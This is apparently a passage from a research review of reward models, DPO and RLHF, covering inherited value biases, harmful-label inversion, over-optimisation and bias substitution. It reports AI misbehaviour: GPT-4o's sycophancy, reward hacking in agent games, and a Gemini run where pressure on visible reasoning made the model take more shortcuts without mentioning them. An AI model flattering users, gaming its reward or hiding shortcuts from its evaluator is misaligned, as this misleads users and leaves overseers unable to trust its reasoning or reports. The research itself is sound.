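One reason for the weak link is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes do no harm in reinforcement learning and others help. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never produces has little effect on a training run of limited length. A mistake can help if raters like the gushing review best but the policy starts out writing mostly mixed reviews. Training with accurate scores can stall at the mixed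 review, because it is better than average and the policy samples it often. A reward model that wrongly gives the mixed review a low score can get the policy to the gushing review faster. The paper also introduces versions of ranking accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than standard accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

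Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, which affects how quickly reinforcement learning can improve a policy. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, explicit reward models separated the held-out UltraFeedback responses by 1.01 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.81 for implicit reward models.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the better evaluator also trains a better policy. They gave Gemma-2B an initial round of DPO, then had it write eight responses to each new prompt. An evaluator picked the best and worst, and these pairs were used for another round of DPO. After two of these further rounds, the policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Both runs used fresh responses, so the difference came from the evaluator. This is a single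 result for one small model, and it measures general helpfulness, not the positions the model takes on questions of value.

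## The values a reward model inherits from its base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so its scores depend on hidden states that formed mostly during pretraining, on text that no rater judged. Where the preference pairs don't determine which response should score higher, the reward model's pretraining may. A policy trained with a separate reward model could therefore acquire preferences that came from neither the raters nor its own pretraining.

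### Scoring every one-word answer

To look for such preferences, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. They call the highest-scoring tokens optimal and the lowest-scoring ones pessimal.

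Two of the ten reward models came from one developer, who trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top score, 4.56, to "LOVE". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first at 3.36 and "LOVE" fourth at 3.25. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to broken code.

Some odd preferences may come from the preference pairs rather than from pretraining. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", and Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in rejected responses. A preference for common words is more likely to be inherited from the base model. After controlling for how positive each word is, more frequent words scored significantly higher in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing"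 question, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing. Raters had no obvious reason to favour common words, but predicting them is much of what a base model learns.

The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similarly the ten reward models ranked tokens. But much of that 27% could also be explained by the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, and most of the models also differed in training data or size, so it took a second study to isolate the base model's effect.

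### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models again with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

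Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing". The effect size was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten best answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words on average and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

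A second dictionary covers moral concepts. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, the difference for care reversed, as it should if the models treat care as good, but the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not. A model that valued authority should rank it low as an answer to "the worst thing", so these three results may reflect a tendency to rank certain words highly whatever the question, more than what the model values.

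### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already exist in the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same difference in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

They also calculated an implicit reward with Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the policy, which is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw log-ratio is a poor guide, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

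score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 10% under Gemma and 40% under Llama. Its score is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. A junk token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a million has a log-ratio ten times as large, but its score is only 0.000007.

For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest of all the tokens in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with model size.

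### How much preference data it takes to remove

To control for training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Both models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one for words such as "families".

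They then trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but the quantity mattered. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow at all on the Skywork data and remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

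Two reward models from the developer of the "love" and "freedom" models still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The developer's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's leanings, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

These experiments make a good case that the base model affects a reward model's scores even when the training pairs are the same. But they cover one-word answers to an abstract question of a kind that ordinary preference data rarely addresses. The base model's preferences may affect scores less on subjects that raters' choices cover well, such as whether to praise a poem.

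### Harmful labels in one domain

Preference data can also change a reward model's judgements on subjects the data doesn't cover. In language models, "emergent misalignment" means fine-tuning on harmful examples in one narrow area causes bad behaviour in others. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether this also happens in reward models.

They took two strong open reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer marked as chosen. In one pair, a two-year-old has just had a first seizure. The chosen answer says there is usually no need to go to the emergency department, and the rejected one says a medical professional must see her that day. The test set had 799 new pairs covering the training domain and seven others, including law, home safety and relationships.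 Different language models wrote the training and test pairs, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the training pairs.

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs, either with DPO or with SFT on the chosen answers alone. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful answer.

| Model and training | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
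| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama reward model | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama language model, DPO | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Llama language model, SFT | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen reward model | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen language model, DPO | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Qwen language model, SFT | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |

(The paper also prints 95.5% for the Llama reward model after financial training, but its figures for the eight domains average 97.6%.)

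Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to this kind of inversion. The reward models did move further, but "favoured" has two meanings in the table. For a reward model, it means the harmful answer got the higher score, while for a language model it means the harmful answer had the higher average log-probability per token, which DPO doesn't train directly. As in the earlier poem example, the implicit reward can be higher for an answer to which the policy still gives a lower probability, so DPO may have changed the language model's implicit reward more than these figures reflect.

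The language models' behaviour changed much less than their rankings. On eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, and the DPO models gave none in 800 attempts. The reward models' inversion was also weaker on this kind of question. The Llama reward model had learned to prefer harmful advice in many domains, but not harm in general. Given pairs of answers to the same questions, it preferred the harmful one 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

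A reward is the inner product of the final hidden state and the scalar head's weights, so it depends on the angle between them. In the original Llama reward model, the hidden states of sound answers averaged 77.9° from the scalar head and those of harmful answers 92.8°, which corresponds to scores of about 30 and −7. By the tenth of 63 training steps, fine-tuning had removed most of this difference in angle, but sound answers still scored higher. A further rotation of a few degrees then inverted the ranking, leaving harmful answers about one degree closer to the scalar head than sound ones.

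As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the reward models to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. This caused the same squeezing, but the Llama reward model preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of test pairs. The inversion therefore required the harmful labels, but it is unknown whether it also required the squeezing. Most of the results come from single training runs, on reward models from one developer.

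The change barely shows in the overall RewardBench 2 score. The Llama reward model fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, and both versions still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen reward model, at 77.9. The safety score is more informative, with drops of 6.6 to 12.2 points across the four fine-tuned models. But a developer who tested only the medically trained Llama model would see a safety score of 85.3 and might think it acceptable.

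### Inspecting an evaluator before using it

A developer can examine a reward model before any policy trains on it, for example by running the every-token search or by measuring which features of a response earn reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *SEAL*, using a small open reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before the reward model trained on HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

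The trained reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked against it both before and after training. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models may share a notion of helpfulness and harmlessness from pretraining, but they couldn't test this without the pretraining data. The human labels on those pairs may also be poor, since many of the paired responses were nearly indistinguishable.

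OpenAI's *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model's preferences in readable rubrics. The method trains a language model to write the rubrics and rewards it when a judge following a rubric agrees with the reward model. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rubrics described a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and confidently confirm it. A reward model trained on experts' preferences put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. The rubrics reproduced about 76% of the first reward model's choices, so they could have missed some of its preferences.

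Reward models are still biased, even though they can be inspected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups.

Christian and colleagues point out that DPO leaves no separate reward model to study. The weighted log-ratio can still be used to compare a DPO policy with its reference model. To test this measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and all ten were the highest-scoring tokens. With DPO, though, this comparison is possible only after the policy has started to change.

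### From the reward model to the policy

The closed-form optimum shows how an inherited preference could reach the policy. The Llama-based reward model scores "freedom" 0.11 above "LOVE", while the Gemma-based one scores "LOVE" at least 0.70 above "freedom". If the policy's reference model assigns the two words equal probability, the optimal policy under the Llama-based reward model would favour "freedom" by only 1.1 to 1 at β = 1, but by 3 to 1 at β = 0.1. Under the Gemma-based reward model, it would favour "LOVE" by at least 2 to 1 at β = 1 and by more than 1,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. So two developers with the same policy and preference data could in principle get opposite answers because they chose different base models for the reward model.

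DPO doesn't pass on a reward model's inherited leanings, because it uses no separate reward model, but it doesn't remove the policy's own. If the preference pairs don't involve love or freedom, a DPO policy built on Gemma will probably keep favouring love about as much as its reference model did. RLHF also starts from the policy's leaning and adds the reward model's. When the two models share a base, as they often do, the reward model may reinforce the policy's existing leaning. A reward model with a different base might offset it.

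No study appears to have traced an inherited bias from a reward model to a policy trained with it. Christian and colleagues write that the bias matters for downstream language models, but they infer this from the tokens that the reward models score highest. Puri and Prakash say they haven't shown that an inverted reward model corrupts a policy. They consider it plausible because rewards from a language-model grader made policies misaligned in other experiments.

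The closest measurement is of a bias that researchers planted. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), they trained a reward model to favour a particular kind of response when the document in the prompt contained a trigger. The trigger raised that response's reward by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but its effects in the trained policy were only about 0.08 and 0.12. About 17% to 23% of the bias therefore reached the policy, and the paper attributes the reduction to the KL penalty. The fraction may differ for inherited values. Training has more chances to pick up a leaning that affects many prompts than one tied to a rare trigger, and a smaller β, which weakens the KL penalty, would let more of it reach the policy.

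## Over-optimisation, with and without a separate reward model

The harder training pushes a policy towards an evaluator's preferences, the more of those preferences the policy picks up, including the mistaken ones. Its responses usually improve at first, but past a certain point they stop improving or get worse while their scores keep rising. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

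In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted reward model ranks its training pairs well but new pairs badly. An over-optimised policy earns high scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what people want.

### A reward model in place of people

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation, but collecting enough human judgements to measure it was too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, compared 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxy's score, using either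 PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

The researchers plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple curves fitted well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is zero at the start. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first and b measures how quickly the improvement runs out. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

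Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The table uses made-up coefficients, with a = 1 throughout.

| Method | b | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
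| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

Cutting b by a fifth moves both peaks further out, but moves the reinforcement learning peak much more. Using a bigger proxy reward model has a similar effect. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of proxy, while b shrank steadily as the proxy grew.

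More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the data with new comparisons helped substantially, while repeating the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

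Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same rise in the proxy's score, so its later peaks in the table don't show that it is the safer method. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy's score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Reviews that the proxy scores 2 points above average would then have gold scores only 1 point above average, on average. Choosing reviews with higher proxy scores would still yield better reviews, but the expected gain in gold score would be half the gain in proxy score.

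Quality falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well beyond the range where length was a sign of quality. Gao and colleagues think such failures account for most of b. They also describe failures in which a policy actively manipulates its evaluator, but they didn't expect to see these because their models were too weak.

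The researchers acknowledge that the design leaves out an important source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. If the gold model gave high scores to gushing reviews, a policy that learned to gush would show no over-optimisation. The gold and proxy models were also both built on GPT-3, so they may share some errors, and the measured fall could understate the real one.

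### The same curve with no reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO avoids over-optimisation, given that it has no separate reward score to maximise. Using summaries of Reddit posts, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, each with seven values of β. SLiC uses the same implicit rewards as DPO, but a pair of summaries stops affecting training once the preferred one's reward exceeds the other's by 1. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

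Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In runs whose β let the policy move furthest, quality peaked after only a quarter of the pass and then declined. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. Further runs with Gemma 2 2B and with HH-RLHF showed similar trends.

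Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had argued that DPO drifts too far because one-sided labels put no upper limit on its implicit rewards. IPO's better results support this argument. But SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO even though its loss does have a limit, so unbounded rewards can't be the whole explanation.

The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 also fitted these win rates well, which is a little surprising for methods that use no reinforcement learning. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, had a similar error, so the good fit isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. The two studies also can't be used to tell which approach over-optimises more, because they used different models, tasks and judges.

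### What there is to exploit

In RLHF, the reward model scores new responses from the policy throughout training, and eventually it scores some of them too highly. Offline DPO doesn't generate or score new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute its over-optimisation to the dataset covering only a minute fraction of possible responses, so that the loss leaves the policy's behaviour largely undetermined.

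Their simplest example has three responses, only two of which appear in the data. In terms of the poem, suppose the reference model gives a gushing review and a list of faults a probability of 0.45 each, and a soup recipe 0.10. One rater prefers the gushing review and another prefers the list. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the gushing review and the list are equally probable.

| Response | Reference model | Another policy with the same loss |
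| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls it wonderful | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Lists the faults | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Recipe for soup | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The loss does not train the policy to produce the recipe, but training on other prompts changes the same weights. If those changes happen to make the recipe more likely, the loss does not counteract them. Under RLHF's objective, the second policy would incur a KL penalty of about 2.2 times β, so it would score lower than the reference model unless the reward model overrated the recipe.

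The researchers checked that this failure occurs in real training, using a small network that makes a series of three-way choices. They first trained it to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied each method to a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made the two sequences in the data less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

This shows that the mechanism exists, but not that it caused the decline in the Reddit summaries. There, length was the feature the models had most clearly come to rely on. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on new prompts, the length of a response predicted its implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and better at all sizes when β kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or little room to depart from the reference model,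 relies on the simplest features of the preferred responses. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

A DPO trainer also gets less warning of over-optimisation. In RLHF, the trainer can hold back a second evaluator. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and watched for the point where the two models' scores diverged. DPO's own training statistics are a poor substitute, since Rafailov and colleagues found that, for a given model size, neither the accuracy of the implicit reward nor the training loss was clearly related to the quality of the policy's summaries. A DPO trainer therefore has to generate responses and have them judged separately. A second reward model also misses some problems, because it is trained on the same raters' preferences and will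 give high scores to whatever they liked.

### KL penalties and pessimism

The usual remedy in RLHF is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early, because the gold score in their runs depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

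Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic, so that it gives low scores to responses about which the preference data says little. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimise

(average score of its own best-of-n picks) − (average score of the reference model's responses) + w × (loss on the preference pairs),

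where w is a fixed weight. Suppose the reward model has a blind spot and gives 10 points to a review that repeats "wonderful" fifty times. Best-of-n sampling will select that review whenever it comes up, so the first term pushes its score down. No preference pair contains anything like it, so lowering its score doesn't affect the last term. The reward model can't mark down an ordinary gushing review so freely if raters often chose such reviews, because its predictions of their choices would suffer.

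The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, and had a larger language model compare its summaries with human ones. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
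| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy. This is compatible with the earlier finding about stopping early, since the table compares runs at the end of training. The pessimistic model did best with no penalty, even though the policy ended up very far from where it began. So distance from the reference model is harmful only because an ordinary reward model becomes unreliable there.

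The practical gain was small in this test. The best pessimistic run beat ordinary PPO by 0.6 points and DPO, which scored 38.8%, by 2 points. The gap was wider on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3%, DPO 95.0% and ordinary PPO 91.8%.

Pessimism deals with responses the raters never saw. It doesn't protect against a preference they really had. If raters consistently rewarded flattery, the data will support a high score for it.

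### Refreshing the evaluator

A trainer can also stop now and then, collect new judgements of the policy's current output, and update the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a and b stay constant and the trainer covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the final gold score would rise by b × d × log k. In the third row of the table of peaks, four stages would raise the score from 1.36 to 3.24.

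Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this in a setting where expert judgements are scarce. Stronger models stood in for the experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging short stories by Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 judging research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. The proxy was the same model as the policy, prompted to act as a grader. When the proxy was left unchanged, the policy began to over-optimise against it within a few hundred steps. For stories, training on this proxy achieved 8% of the improvement that the policy gained from training directly on the expert's scores, and for research plans it achieved 39%.

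Updating only the grader's instructions did not produce the steady gains that the formula predicts. New rubrics based on the expert's comments recovered up to 35% for stories, using about 3,000 expert judgements, a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. Nearly all of that recovery came before the second revision. After a round of optimisation, the grader agreed less with the expert about the policy's new stories, and revising the rubric generally did not restore the original level of agreement. The assumption of constant coefficients therefore seems too optimistic, at least for a proxy whose weights never change.

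Retraining the grader worked much better. When it learned to reproduce the expert's full written judgements, training recovered about 80% of the improvement for stories with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it for research plans with 10 times fewer. A grader with a scalar head, trained only on the expert's numerical scores, was exploited within 200 steps of every update, though it had as much data as the largest of the other story runs. Learning the expert's reasons as well as the scores therefore made the grader harder to exploit. However, the researchers ran each method only once or twice, and real experts may be less consistent than a language model.

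### Removing one bias can feed another

Penalising what a policy is known to exploit can backfire, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a strong open reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. They tested three penalty sizes, including zero, with four runs of each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
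| --- | --- | --- |
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that because hedging takes up space and reward models score confident answers higher, a policy penalised for length drops its caveats first. Some accuracy may also have been lost because shorter responses leave less room to work out the answer.

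A developer who tested only the corrected reward model might miss all this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Their proof constructs four cases with the same reward model and test results, but the policies turn out differently because they started from different reference models. The remedy is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward model and measure several biases in its responses. None of 30 published attempts to correct such biases, including some for DPO, had reported enough to rule out such a replacement.

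A length penalty might encourage flattery by favouring replies that side with the user. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the training experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

### Two cases from practice

The flattering version of GPT-4o reached all users on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Along with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Lambert guesses that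 reinforcement learning increased whichever reward was easiest to increase.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the new version based on the trial results.

In the experiment with the gold reward model, the measure standing in for people fell. Here, the reactions of real users, the nearest thing to a gold standard, looked positive until the model was in general use. The error came from the gap between what people click on and what is good for them, which the gold-model design leaves out. DPO would probably not have helped, because if OpenAI had turned the same clicks into preference pairs, those pairs would have favoured agreeable answers too.

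In the second case, the evaluator could see the model's written reasoning. Google analysed this existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on that reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the evaluator couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

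The 61% figure probably overstates the change in openness. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell only 10%, from 89 to 80. Most of the drop would come from the model writing less about shortcuts rather than admitting to fewer of them. The run was small and not part of any production model. Even so, anyone relying on the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

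### Bad outputs and changed values

When quality falls, the policy may have found text that the evaluator scores wrongly, or it may have acquired a general tendency that shows up in many situations. Lambert gives the example of an over-optimised model that repeatedly answers "Javascript", which is a bad output but no reason to conclude that the model values JavaScript. GPT-4o, by contrast, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency appeared across very different conversations, so it is reasonable to call it a change in values, in the sense of behaviour that carries over from one situation to another. The length penalty caused a milder change of this kind, overconfidence that appeared on factual questions from outside the training prompts.

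Bad outputs and changed values can also occur separately. The "Javascript" model got worse without any evident change in values, and GPT-4o's values changed without a drop in its measured quality. The curves for RLHF and DPO measure only quality, so we can't tell from them whether the models' values had shifted.

A policy can score well and behave badly without wanting the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play small grid-based games in which the visible reward differs from a hidden score for safe behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between the two in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers put this down to poor exploration, saying the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and settled on it before they came across a safer one.

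Good behaviour can mislead in the same way. One game tests whether an agent will avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had walked onto the switch-off square after mistaking it for an item to collect.

In the run that Google analysed, pressure on the model's reasoning led it to write less about its shortcuts. This could be a narrow habit of wording or the beginning of something more like concealment. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that small exploits can grow into deception once a model learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. None of these experiments tested whether any model has made its evaluator's approval a goal.

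A useful test of the praising model would remove whatever the evaluator was overrating. If its reward model gave too much credit for the word "wonderful", we could ask the policy to mark the poem out of ten, or to say whether the writer should spend their savings on printing it. Sound answers would suggest that training had mostly affected the policy's choice of words. A nine out of ten and a recommendation to print would mean that training had also made its judgement too favourable.

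## Whether the advantage comes from the reward model or from fresh samples

RLHF with PPO uses both a separate reward model and fresh responses from the policy, so either could explain why its results differ from offline DPO's. The table shows the four combinations.

| | Fixed set of responses | Fresh responses from the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No separate reward model | Offline DPO | DPO on new pairs, ranked by the policy's implicit reward |
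| Separate reward model | Distillation into the policy | PPO, or online DPO with a reward model |

Most published comparisons set offline DPO against PPO, which differs in using both a separate reward model and fresh samples. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, attributes RLHF's higher win rates to the combination of the policy training on its own responses and the reward model generalising well enough to score them. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a December 2023 Interconnects newsletter post, Lambert had raised the two factors as separate open questions, asking whether DPO's implicit reward behaves like an ordinary reward model's score and how DPO makes up for getting no feedback on new samples.

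### PPO against DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, offline DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%.

They also tried iterative DPO, a version of online DPO that works in rounds, with a reward model as the evaluator. It scored 0.678, which closes 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. But iterative DPO adds both a reward model and fresh samples, so we can't tell which helped. The remaining 37% presumably comes from something else, such as the PPO algorithm or how often PPO collects new samples.

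On a safety dataset, DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5% when both started from a model fine-tuned on the Alpaca tasks. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO to 71.8%. Dropping the pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8% but made its responses less helpful. These changes closed most of the safety gap without a reward model or fresh samples, though PPO's responses were still more helpful.

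The paper's best-known results are on programming problems. On CodeContests, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and offline DPO none. However, the feedback came from running the code on test cases, so these results can't show the value of a learned reward model.

PPO's success also depended on its settings. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, a basic version with a small batch size solved 18.0%, compared with 38.6% for the SFT model. After three changes to the training procedure, PPO solved 44.4%. Poor settings can hurt DPO too. Lambert noted in the newsletter post that NVIDIA had found PPO performed slightly better than DPO, but had trained DPO with a higher learning rate than more successful DPO experiments used.

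A toy experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to separating the causes. It had eight prompts and eight possible responses, and the preference pairs covered only some of the responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some of the uncovered responses. DPO raised the probability of one of these from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept them rare. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the responses the policy produces. In this case, PPO's advantage didn't require a more accurate evaluator.

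### The same pairs in a different order

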